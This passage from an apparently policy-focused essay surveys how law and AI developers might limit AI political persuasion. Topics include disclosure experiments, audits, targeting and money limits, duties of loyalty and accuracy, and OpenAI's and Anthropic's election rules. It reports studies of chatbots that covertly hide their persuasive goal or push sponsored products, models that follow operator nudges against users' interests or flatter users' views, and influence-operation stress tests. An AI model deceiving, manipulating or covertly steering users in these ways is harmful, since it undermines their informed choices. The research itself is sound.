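Rauchfleisch and Jungherr gave another group the same label plus the chatbot's actual instructions. These participants learned which policy it would argue for, that it would use facts and evidence, and that it was instructed to hide its goal. Their opinions moved 6.3 points, about half as far as everyone else's. They also argued back more, supported heavier penalties for the campaign and found its methods less acceptable, though they were no angrier.

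The experiment can't show which part of the disclosure mattered. An order to hide the goal would make most people suspicious, but a campaign that had to publish its instructions would delete that order. A real disclosure law could therefore have a smaller effect than disclosure had in the experiment.

A second project suggests that the order to hide isn't essential. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (Orchinik and Rand, 2026) reports two experiments with 3,208 Americans, who each talked to a chatbot that tried to change their view of a political topic. Some first read a short warning that language models can have motives beyond accuracy, can be prompted to persuade or manipulate, and may emphasise one side. Without the warning, opinions moved about 8.4 points. The warning cut this by 48 per cent (confidence interval 37 to 60 per cent) and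 did not measurably reduce people's trust in AI generally.

In the second of these experiments, some participants also learned which way the chatbot would argue, and this made no detectable difference. If the result holds up, a standard warning might protect people about as well as a disclosure tailored to each campaign, and it would be much easier to enforce. The paper has not yet been peer reviewed. Both projects also measured opinions straight after a single conversation, and people who see the same warning every day may stop reading it.

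Other evidence is less encouraging. In *Sensed but Not Told* (2026), a chatbot secretly adapted to people's physiological signals. When participants were told, they rated it much less persuasive, but the direction in which their attitudes moved did not clearly change. The disclosure always came halfway through the session, so its effect is hard to separate from the effect of time.

*Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) reports an experiment in which 2,012 frequent e-book readers chose a book to keep from a catalogue where a random fifth of the titles were sponsored. Of those using an ordinary search page that ranked sponsored books near the top, 22 per cent chose a sponsored book, about what chance would produce. Of those using a chatbot instructed to promote the sponsored books, 61 per cent chose one. When people were warned in advance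 and each promoted book was labelled "Sponsored", the share was still 55.5 per cent, and the difference could be due to chance.

People may not mind who paid for a book recommendation if the book looks good, but may consider a political message's purpose when deciding whether to believe it. This is a guess that would reconcile the results. A tenant who saw "sponsored by the landlords' association" above a study of rent control might react like Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's participants or like the readers.

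When Salvi and colleagues told the chatbot to hide its intent, it was less effective, at 41 per cent, but only about 15 per cent of people noticed any bias. Users would therefore rarely catch a sponsor who broke a disclosure law.

Disclosure also weakens persuasion regardless of its quality. A public health agency's chatbot that explained vaccines honestly might lose half its effect too. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr point out that governments and other institutions could face this problem when they use chatbots to inform people.

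### Publishing a chatbot's political instructions

A law could make anyone who runs a political chatbot name its sponsor and publish its instructions. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr suggest the EU's regulation on political advertising as a model, because it already requires ads to name their sponsors and explain how they were targeted. A similar rule for general chatbots would cover standing instructions that affect political answers, such as the sentence in X's template that tilted Grok's claims about abortion.

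Publishing that sentence would help researchers more than voters, who could not have guessed the tilt from reading it. A company could also train the same tilt into a model, leaving no such sentence to publish.

In the United States, a requirement to disclose the sponsor's name is the easiest part to defend, because the Supreme Court has upheld similar rules for political spending. A requirement to disclose the AI's instructions would be harder to defend. In *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024), the Ninth Circuit blocked parts of a California law that made social media companies report how they define and handle categories such as hate speech and disinformation. The court treated these reports as compelled speech about contested subjects. A campaign would also argue that disclosing its instructions would reveal its strategy to its opponents.

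### Independent audits and access to data

Erikson wants companies to write policies on voting advice, and outside auditors to check both the policies and the advice. A politically independent agency could oversee the work. Where none exists, governments or companies could fund universities and civil society groups to do it, or the law could make companies hire their own auditors, as the EU does under the Digital Services Act. California's legislature passed a bill requiring independent audits of AI models, aimed mainly at catastrophic risks rather than elections, but Governor Newsom vetoed it in September 2024.

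Audits would cover influence that users can't see, including slanted summaries, wrong deadlines and undeclared payments. They have found problems before, but it is less clear that companies fix them. The Dutch data protection authority publicised chatbots' poor voting advice in October 2025, and its test before the next elections found a bias against local parties. The two tests differed, so the second doesn't prove that the companies ignored the first.

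Auditors can learn a lot by asking a chatbot questions, but not how many people received a given answer. Only the company has those records, and handing them over raises privacy problems because people tell chatbots about their health and marriages. Researchers could instead work with counts and samples from which the company had removed personal details. The Regulatory Review notes that no American framework requires platforms to give researchers the access they have in the EU.

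A law requiring companies to publish audits of political bias could be challenged as compelled speech, as the reports in *X Corp. v. Bonta* were. An easier first step would be to protect researchers from lawsuits when their tests break a chatbot's terms of use. This would not compel anyone to speak, though it would not give researchers access to the company's records.

### Limits on targeting

Limits on targeting would cover the anti-tram campaign's anniversary message to the grieving resident. The *People-First Chatbot Bill* (2026), a model law from the Electronic Privacy Information Center, an American privacy group, would restrict companies from using personal data from outside a chatbot to shape its answers. This restriction seems to cover answers on any subject, although any advertising rules in the bill would not apply to campaigns, because it defines advertisements as promoting only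 goods and services. The resident could sue for violations of the bill's privacy protections. But the restriction on outside data would not cover anything she said about her brother in the chat itself.

Such limits would probably reduce persuasion overall only slightly, since tailoring made messages little more persuasive in the large British experiment. The better argument for them is that people should not have their private losses used against them, even if the tactic rarely works.

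An American privacy law would work best if it covered every use of the data. In *Sorrell v. IMS Health* (2011), the Supreme Court struck down a Vermont law that kept drug companies from using pharmacy records to market to doctors, partly because others could still use the same records. A privacy rule that applied only to political campaigns would have a similar weakness. Erikson instead proposes making chatbots show users when and how a political advertisement was aimed at them, which would leave the targeting itself lawful.

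### Limits on money

Of these measures, only limits on money directly target unequal power. Bruce Schneier and Nathan Sanders proposed them in *Defending against AI Lobbyists* (Schneier on Security, February 2023). They argued that trying to detect AI text would fail and would penalise constituents who use AI to express themselves, and that slowing politics down would not weaken people who are already powerful. They preferred limits on contributions, wider disclosure of lobbying, and tougher penalties for organisations that benefit when AI impersonates constituents. They mainly recommended making it easier for people to take part, for example through paid leave to vote or testify and childcare at public meetings.

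A cap on money restricts AI persuasion only if the persuasion remains expensive. If a conversation costs a few pennies, a small budget buys many conversations. Money still matters while it is expensive to get people to talk to the AI, but a limit on donations would not restrict a company that slanted its own popular chatbot.

The US Supreme Court ruled in *Buckley v. Valeo* (1976) that legislatures can limit donations to candidates but not independent spending. In 2010 a federal appeals court also struck down the limits on donations to groups that only spend independently. Schneier and Sanders wanted limits on political action committees "of all types", which would require the courts to overturn precedent. In Britain, spending limits already apply to much campaigning at election time, and Parliament could extend them without this obstacle.

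A 2026 California bill would protect one official channel for public opinion. *SB 1159* (California Senate Privacy, Digital Technologies, and Consumer Protection Committee, 2026) explains that terms such as "member of the public" in certain open government laws would not include AI systems. An AI agent could then no longer claim a citizen's right to take part in a hearing, but a citizen who used AI to write her own comment would presumably keep her rights.

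### A duty of loyalty to the user

A voter who asks a chatbot about rent control may assume that it is designed to serve her interests, but the company that runs it can instruct it to do otherwise. Legal scholars including Jack Balkin, Neil Richards and Woodrow Hartzog have argued that companies entrusted with people's data should owe those people duties like those of a doctor or lawyer. A duty of loyalty covering chatbots would forbid a company from steering its users for its own benefit or a sponsor's.

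Current models do not reliably favor the user's interests over the operator's. *Just Ask for a Table* (2026) describes an earlier study of 23 leading models, most of which recommended a sponsored flight at about twice the price when their operator nudged them to. In the paper's own tests, a short request from the user greatly reduced such recommendations, and the most effective request cut the rate by a factor of 47 in ten openly available models. But users can protect themselves this way only if they suspect they need to.

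The price of a flight shows how much a traveller loses when a chatbot is disloyal, but politics has no similar measure. If loyalty means serving a tenant's interests, somebody has to decide whether those include cheaper rent now or more housing later. If it means serving her wishes, the chatbot may flatter her opinions. A narrower duty avoids both problems by forbidding a chatbot to favour a political side in return for hidden payments from third parties or on their hidden instructions.

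Washington State has enacted a rule for minors that restricts "manipulative engagement techniques." IAPP's *A view from DC* reports that these include building romantic bonds or seeking gifts and purchases to keep a relationship going. Legislators could define this sort of manipulation by listing the conduct, but there is no agreed list for politics.

Neither version of the duty would cover a campaign's own agent, which works for the campaign, openly or secretly, and not for the user. The duty would be most useful against a company that slanted the chatbot its users rely on every day. In an American court, the company would cite *Moody* and claim the right to make editorial choices. Supporters of the duty would reply that the state already regulates what lawyers tell their clients. The Supreme Court made that argument harder in *NIFLA v. Becerra* (2018), when it declined to treat professionals'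 speech as a separate category with weaker protection. A ban on hidden payments has better prospects than a general duty to serve the user, because it resembles existing rules against undisclosed sponsorship.

### A duty of accuracy

Sandra Wachter, Brent Mittelstadt and Chris Russell of Oxford argue in *Do large language models have a legal duty to tell the truth?* (2024) that European law should make developers reduce what they call careless speech, meaning answers that sound authoritative but contain subtle errors, leave out uncertainty or favour one side. They found that existing duties to tell the truth mostly apply to particular professions and sectors. They want developers to bring their models closer to the truth through open, democratic processes, so that companies do not decide alone what counts as true.

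Such a duty could be narrow or broad. Burtell and Woodside, drawing on work by Owain Evans and colleagues, describe a narrow standard under which an AI avoids statements it could feasibly have recognised as too likely to be false. A broad standard would also require it to avoid misleading people with true statements. The narrow standard would cover the landlords' false claim that a cap emptied half the flats in another city, but only the broad one would cover an agent that recites just the true facts that count against the cap.

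Accuracy rules would probably make persuasion more truthful without making it much weaker, because Hackenburg and colleagues found that accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally associated with persuasive effect.

American courts would almost certainly reject a general duty of accuracy for political speech. A rule about voting procedures is much safer legally. The FAIR Elections Act, a bill from Senate Democrats, would ban knowingly distributing false AI-generated content about when, where or how to vote, or who may vote, in order to stop somebody from voting. Biometric Update's *US senators propose curbs on AI-generated election deception* reports that the bill covers text as well as images, audio and video. The bill is close to the narrow statute that Judge Mendez thought might survive, but it wouldn't apply to a chatbot that gives a wrong deadline by mistake.

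### Could governments turn these rules on their critics?

All these rules would give officials some power over political speech, and governments have already used other powers against AI output critical of them. In early 2024, Google's Gemini gave an unflattering answer when asked whether Narendra Modi, India's prime minister, was a fascist. An Indian minister said the answer broke the law, and the government soon told large platforms to get permission before releasing unreliable AI models. It dropped that demand two weeks later, after the industry protested. In July 2025 a Turkish court blocked some of Grok's output after it insulted President Erdoğan. China's 2023 rules require generative AI to uphold "core socialist values", alongside the harmless-sounding demand that providers make their services more accurate and reliable.

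American officials have used consumer protection law. In July 2025 Missouri's attorney general demanded information from Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Meta, complaining that chatbots had ranked Donald Trump last among recent presidents on antisemitism. He suggested such answers might be deceptive business practices, although the ranking was an opinion.

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the national consumer protection agency, has since proposed something similar. According to SAN's *FTC takes aim at AI bias*, it would treat companies as potentially deceptive if "undisclosed ideological objectives" distort their chatbots' answers. This looks like a disclosure rule, since a company could presumably comply by announcing its slant, but the FTC would first have to decide which answers were distorted. It has already accused Colorado of using an AI law to coerce companies into serving the state's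 ideological objectives. A different administration could use the same policy against a chatbot that leaned towards Trump.

Defenders of regulation reply that rules on disclosure, money and audits don't require officials to decide which opinions are harmful. For each proposal, the table shows whether this is true and one way a government might abuse the proposal.

| Rule | What officials would have to decide | Possible abuse |
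|---|---|---|
| Label AI accounts | Whether a person or a machine runs the account | Investigating only the opposition's accounts |
| Name the sponsor and purpose | Who pays, and for what | Exposing donors to retaliation |
| Publish political instructions | Which instructions are political | Pressing companies to rewrite those it dislikes |
| Audit chatbots | Which questions to ask and what a fair answer is | Choosing tests that a critical chatbot will fail |
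| Limit targeting | Whether a message used forbidden data | Exempting the government's own messages |
| Limit money | What counts as campaign spending | Setting limits that favour incumbents |
| Duty of loyalty | What serves the user, or whether there was a hidden payment | Calling criticism of the government disloyal to users |
| Duty of accuracy | What is true | Punishing true claims as false |

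The reply works well for labels, sponsors, targeting and money, because bank records and server logs can settle most disputes, but it only partly works for audits. An auditor can check whether a chatbot treats two sides alike without saying which side is right, as Tsirtsis and colleagues did with posts about abortion. But someone still has to decide which disputes have two sides that deserve equal treatment, because a chatbot would be wrong to treat supporters and opponents of vaccination alike.

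A duty of loyalty is safe from abuse if it covers only hidden payments and instructions. A duty of accuracy is open to abuse unless it is limited to matters such as polling dates. The rules that are safest from abuse therefore still allow some of the most troubling influence, including an AI agent that openly tells voters only the true facts that favor one side.

Even a neutral rule can do damage if officials enforce it selectively. A government could investigate every missing label on the opposition's accounts and ignore missing labels on its own. Disclosure can also endanger people, which is why the Supreme Court refused in 1958 to let Alabama obtain the membership lists of the NAACP, a civil rights organisation.

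Much depends on who enforces the rules. Most of the state chatbot proposals in the Future of Privacy Forum's *Common Chatbot Provisions* (2026) rely on attorneys general and civil penalties. Most state attorneys general are elected, and many go on to run for governor, so one could have to decide whether to investigate a chatbot that had been telling voters about his or her own record. A smaller group of proposals also lets private people sue. Private lawsuits make it harder for a government to protect its friends, but they also let a rich campaign sue a small critic in the last week of an election.

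## What could AI developers and platforms do where the law does not reach?

The First Amendment doesn't bind private companies, so an AI developer can refuse lawful political work, and under the reasoning in *Moody* the amendment may protect that refusal. The developer can close a campaign's account the same day, without proving that anyone was harmed. Its rules apply to every campaign that uses its models, so they matter far more than one canvasser's refusal to read a distasteful script.

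Developers write these rules in two kinds of document. A usage policy sets out what customers may do with a model, and the company enforces it by watching for misuse and closing accounts. A behaviour document describes how the model should answer, and the company trains the model to follow it.

### OpenAI's ban on campaigning at scale

The version of OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026) that took effect on 20 November 2026 forbids political campaigning and lobbying. It also forbids manipulating people or exploiting their vulnerabilities, even where the law allows it.

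OpenAI's ban on campaigning is narrower than it sounds. An undated help page, *Political Campaigning Restrictions*, defines campaigning as producing or distributing "scaled campaign messaging" for or against a candidate, party or ballot measure. A politician may use ChatGPT to draft a speech she will give herself, but nobody may use OpenAI's models to run a public campaign chatbot, automate outreach or decide which voters get which messages. OpenAI says the restrictions are meant to give the public, civil society and governments more time to adapt to AI.

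The table applies these rules to the landlords' association that wants to defeat a rent cap in California. American law would allow everything in the table, as long as the association obtained its data lawfully.

| What the association does with OpenAI's models | OpenAI's rule |
|---|---|
| Drafts a speech for its chairwoman to give | Allowed |
| Summarises polls and survey answers for its staff | Allowed |
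| Emails voters a thousand versions of a true argument, after an employee has checked each one | Banned, despite the human check |
| Runs an agent that answers voters' questions about the cap | Banned |
| Publishes hundreds of articles against rent control in a year with no measure on the ballot | Unclear |

The last case is unclear because the definition of campaigning covers only candidates, parties and ballot measures. An association could spend the years between votes persuading people that rent control fails. The separate ban on lobbying might cover this, but the help page doesn't define lobbying.

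OpenAI can apply a rule about scale without deciding whether an argument is manipulative. Someone reading one polite conversation about rents would see nothing wrong, but the company can see that the account has held 50,000 like it.

### What the model should refuse

The 27 October 2025 version of OpenAI's Model Spec, which sets out how its models should behave, barred them from producing content designed to manipulate the political views of specific people or demographic groups (OpenAI, 2025). Neither users nor developers building on the models could switch this rule off. The models were allowed to write a speech praising a candidate for a general audience, but not a letter that played on a neighbour's insecurities to turn him against the mayor.

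In another example, a 41-year-old father says he is thinking of voting for Candidate X and asks the model to change his mind. The model should give him general arguments for the other candidate without tailoring them to him. OpenAI explains that people could otherwise get tailored propaganda by pretending to be the person they wanted to manipulate.

This rule would stop the anti-tram campaign's anniversary message more simply than the EU's ban on manipulative AI, because nobody would have to show significant harm. Yet it mainly restricts tailoring, which made little difference in the large British experiment, and it allows fact-heavy general arguments, which worked best. The rule can also hinder honest campaigners. One of its examples of a forbidden request is a letter to persuade 32-year-old Black men to support abortion bans, whatever the letter contains. A charity that wanted to use a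 widow's typical budget to explain a pension reform to widows might also be refused.

OpenAI's Model Spec includes a promise not to allow the use of its models for targeted or scaled manipulation. The company reorganised the document on 29 October 2026 around five values, which CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines* lists as faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz compared the two versions in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* and found this promise and the company's other "red line" commitments unchanged.

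The revision keeps objectivity as a firm default. According to Infobae's *ChatGPT ahora tiene su propio manual de ética y valores* (2026), users and developers may explicitly ask for a viewpoint, but the model should not infer one from what it thinks they want to hear. In a new example, a user who once mentioned being a committed Democrat asks about a Supreme Court decision on the powers of government agencies. A good answer reports what supporters and critics think of the decision, while a bad one gives only the critics' view. Mowshowitz complains that many of the new examples have obvious answers and don't teach the model how to handle difficult cases. It would be harder to answer a user who asks, "As a Democrat, what should I make of this?"

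The exception for explicit requests lets a conservative magazine offer its readers a chatbot that explains the news from a conservative viewpoint. Readers who know the magazine can allow for its politics, but users of a news app with no known politics can't if the developer told the model to take the same viewpoint and didn't tell them.

### Anthropic's looser rule

Anthropic has moved away from a general ban on campaigning. In 2024, it prohibited customers from using Claude to promote a candidate, party or issue, or to solicit votes or donations. An old version of its policy also covered "campaigns to sway public opinion on specific legislation or policies", which would have included much of what the landlords might do between elections. In August 2025, Anthropic announced that it was revisiting these broad restrictions.

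In 2026, Anthropic's *An update on our election safeguards* gave creating campaign content as an example of a legitimate request that Claude should fulfil. The company also tests whether Claude resists influence operations that use fake personas, fabricated content or deceptive amplification. Anthropic now seems concerned mainly with deception, while OpenAI seems concerned with scale as well. The landlords' 5,000 invented tenants would break both companies' rules, but a thousand versions of a true argument might break only OpenAI's.

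On a set of single requests, some harmful and some legitimate, Claude Opus 4.7 responded appropriately every time. In longer simulated conversations that imitated an influence operation step by step, it did so 94 per cent of the time, and the smaller Sonnet 4.6 90 per cent. A real operation can try repeatedly, and if each attempt had an independent 6 per cent chance of success, at least one of ten would succeed about 46 per cent of the time. But Anthropic also monitors the models in use, and repeated attempts would give it more chances to detect the operation.

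The two companies' behaviour documents also differ. Mowshowitz describes the Model Spec as a set of rules, whereas Anthropic's equivalent, which it calls a constitution, emphasises character and virtue. A model with good judgement might refuse the anniversary message even without a rule about grief. But a campaign can't easily predict what such a model will refuse, and outsiders can't easily show that it has treated two campaigns differently.

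Companies' products also differ in practice. Of the five chatbots that NPR journalists pressed for voting recommendations, only Google's Gemini kept refusing. A campaign that one company turns away can often find another with looser rules.

### Should developers test persuasion before release?

Some developers also publish safety frameworks, which list the dangers they consider severe enough to test for before releasing a model and set out what they will do if the model crosses a threshold. In April 2025 OpenAI stopped its pre-release tests of its models' ability to persuade or manipulate people (Goldman and Kahn, 2025). It said it would address those risks by restricting political campaigning and lobbying in its terms of service and monitoring how people used its models.

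There is a reasonable case for this decision. The damage from persuasion depends on who uses a model and how many people they reach, and pre-release tests can't measure either. It is also hard to set a threshold. AI has proved more persuasive than elite debaters, but nobody has shown that a democracy can cope with persuasion at the debaters' level but not at the AI's.

The argument against relying on monitoring is that it can't reveal how persuasive a new model is. Later training alone apparently made one version of GPT-4o clearly more persuasive than another, so a company that doesn't test for persuasiveness could release a much more persuasive model without knowing it. Monitoring customers for misuse would also miss a slant in the model's everyday answers, because no customer would have asked for it.

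OpenAI signed the EU's Code of Practice, so it has to assess harmful manipulation, though against a threshold it proposes itself. Whether a model passes could depend on what that threshold measures. In Google DeepMind's experiments, models instructed to manipulate people used many more manipulative tactics but produced no measurable increase in changed opinions about policy. A limit on tactics might therefore have stopped a model that a limit on changed opinions would have allowed.

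### Changing how a model argues

Developers could also make their models less manipulative. Training for accuracy is the easiest measure to defend, since Hackenburg and colleagues found that one form of training made claims more accurate without making the model less persuasive. For questions with an official answer, a developer can connect the model to a reliable source. OpenAI's *Election information and safeguards in 2026* (2026, updated 20 October) announced that ChatGPT now uses information on deadlines and polling places that the organisation Democracy Works compiles with election officials.

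Accuracy is harder to enforce when the evidence is incomplete. A model that makes only well-documented claims would favour whoever can pay for research. A landlords' association can commission a study of rent control, while a tenant may have only her own experience of being priced out. To avoid this bias, a developer would have to train the model to report her experience as testimony rather than omit it because no study supports it.

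A developer could instead train the model to refuse to use a list of manipulative techniques, such as false urgency or vilifying opponents. The evidence that this would help is weak, since appeals to fear or guilt were associated with fewer changed minds in the Google DeepMind experiments. The software used to detect these tactics was also unreliable on difficult examples, so a model that relied on similar judgements would refuse to make many fair arguments. For example, someone warning neighbours about a flood ought to sound urgent and may need to frighten them. Such training makes most sense for techniques that involve a checkable falsehood, such as an invented deadline.

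Developers could also have the model give the other side's case. OpenAI says it designs ChatGPT not to conceal relevant facts or viewpoints to nudge a user in a particular direction. Including the other side is a sensible default when a resident asks whether the city should build a tram, but it is less useful to someone who has asked for a speech in favour of the tram and will have to face its opponents anyway.

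Most of the persuasion experiments used one-sided chatbots, so they provide little evidence about how much including opposing arguments would weaken persuasion. A campaign might not become less persuasive by including them, since older research found that messages that raise objections and rebut them often persuade better than messages that ignore them. For example, the landlords' agent could mention the tenants' weakest argument, rebut it, and claim to have been fair.

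Limiting the length and speed of an AI's replies has the most direct evidence behind it, because these limits erased the AI's lead over coached debaters. But the restricted AI still matched some of the best debaters in the world, and a campaign could run a million copies of it. A voter who wants a complicated ballot measure explained would also get a worse answer after a longer wait, and might switch to a faster chatbot.

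A developer could limit the model only when it argues for a side, but would need a reliable way to distinguish arguing from explaining. A list of thirty true facts about tram accidents, for example, could be an argument or an explanation. A campaign that writes its own software could also easily get round the limit by requesting several short replies at once and joining them together.

Developers could test their models for directional bias without restricting what anyone may argue. *OpenAI wants to stop ChatGPT from validating users' political views*, a news article from October 2025, describes such a test by OpenAI. Neutral or slightly slanted questions produced very little bias, and emotionally charged ones produced a moderate amount. Strongly worded liberal questions made the models less objective than strongly worded conservative ones did. A test that used only calm questions would have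 missed most of this bias.

Developers would need to test for bias in each task separately, since Tsirtsis and colleagues found that a model's stated opinions were only a rough guide to the bias in its edits. They would also need to repeat the tests whenever they changed the model's instructions, because one sentence in Grok's instructions accounted for most of its bias on abortion. The main danger is that a company might reduce measured bias by making its chatbot vague. A chatbot that answers every political question with "opinions differ" would look balanced but would not help someone decide how to vote.

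Platforms can act on messages as they reach the public. A tenant who reads one post can't tell that its author is one of 5,000 invented people, but a platform may notice that thousands of new accounts behave alike. It can then remove them, label them or recommend them less. OpenAI adds invisible watermarks to the images its tools generate, and suggests that social media companies could consider these marks when they decide which civic content to recommend. This would help with fake photographs but do little about written arguments, which persuaded people in the experiments.

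### Why not leave it to the companies?

Companies have commercial reasons to neglect these measures. According to the same news article, OpenAI acknowledges that the people who rate answers during training tend to prefer ones that match their own political views. A company that trains a model to please people may therefore also train it to agree with them. Correcting such faults can make a product less popular, as it did when Röttger and colleagues made AI exaggerate writers' opinions less.

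AI developers also have political interests. OpenAI publicly supports two bills in Congress about AI and elections, and voters can ask ChatGPT to assess laws on AI. There is no evidence that the company has slanted those answers. But a developer's usage policy binds its customers, not the developer itself, and the developer can rewrite its published commitments about how its models behave.

OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026) record another revision of the Model Spec on 18 August 2026, less than three months before the October revision. In February 2025, OpenAI said it would no longer publish a blog post about every update but would keep the latest version online. The Express Tribune's *OpenAI updates policy, removes reference to 'politically unbiased' model* (2025) reports that a month earlier the company had removed from a policy paper a statement that AI models should be "politically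 unbiased by default". A spokesperson said this was to streamline the paper, and that other documents still emphasised objectivity.

Some of the current rules have exceptions or an end date. OpenAI has ruled out political advertising in ChatGPT only for "this cycle". Its usage policies also let it exempt approved partners from certain restrictions, case by case. It gives national security work as an example, but the wording does not exclude an exemption for a political campaign. But a company that can change its rules quickly can also correct bad ones. Anthropic's old ban, for example, would have stopped a residents' group from using Claude to write a leaflet about a dangerous junction.

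Developers cannot enforce these rules on people who run open-weight models, because anyone can download such a model and remove its trained refusals, and the developer has no account to close. Hackenburg and colleagues showed that even a model small enough to run on a laptop can become very persuasive, but tuning it took skill and a large set of conversations. A company's refusal may therefore still stop campaigns that want a ready-made tool, though it is least likely to stop the most determined manipulators.

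If companies did enforce their rules faithfully, they would create a different problem by deciding what millions of people may use AI to argue. OpenAI seems to recognise this danger, saying in *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) that it does not want control of AI "concentrated in the hands of a few". It has also asked members of the public to judge answers, and compared their views with the rankings of a GPT-5 model that applied the Model Spec. OpenAI reports that people agreed with the model about 80 per cent of the time, but that the disagreements clustered around limits on speech, including political content. Public support for the rules therefore seems weakest where they limit speech, which is also where they would most affect elections.

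A campaign that loses its account can appeal to OpenAI, but it can't bring a First Amendment claim against a private company. A rule that treats all parties alike can still affect them unequally. If nobody may use AI to talk to voters at scale, the landlords' association can hire a hundred canvassers, while the tenants' union must rely on volunteers. That is a serious problem for anyone who objects to AI persuasion because it favours the rich. A rule against fake people and undisclosed sponsors would hurt the union much less, though it would leave the landlords free to run an honest AI agent at any scale they could afford.

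### What outside audits could repair

Auditors can check whether a company's models follow its own rules. *SpecEval* (2025) did this for 16 models from six developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta. In the main comparison, a model answered test questions and a model from the same company judged whether the answers followed that company's published rules. Claude 3.7 Sonnet averaged 84 per cent and GPT-4.1 averaged 79 per cent, but GPT-4.1 did worse on some important rules, including the one against political manipulation.

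These models are now old. When a company's own model is the judge, the company cannot easily dismiss a bad result as an outsider's misreading. But the judge and the model being tested may share a blind spot, in which case a good result would mean little. OpenAI says its current models do not yet fully reflect the Model Spec, so such audits would show how large the gap is and whether it is shrinking.

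Regular audits would also make it harder for companies to change their rules or their chatbots' answers unnoticed. An auditor could save every version of a company's rules and put the same few thousand political questions to the chatbot each week. If the answers shifted towards one party a month before an election, the public could find out before voting. With access to company records, an auditor could check whether OpenAI closes left-wing campaigns' accounts as readily as right-wing ones, and who has received exemptions. Companies are unlikely to open those records to critics voluntarily, which is one reason to require audits by law.

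An audit can show whether a company follows its own rules, but not which rules it should have. OpenAI and Anthropic could both pass even if only Anthropic let a campaign email a thousand versions of a true argument. Auditors also can't make a company keep a good rule after the next election, or find out what a campaign sends voters using a modified open-weight model on its own computer.
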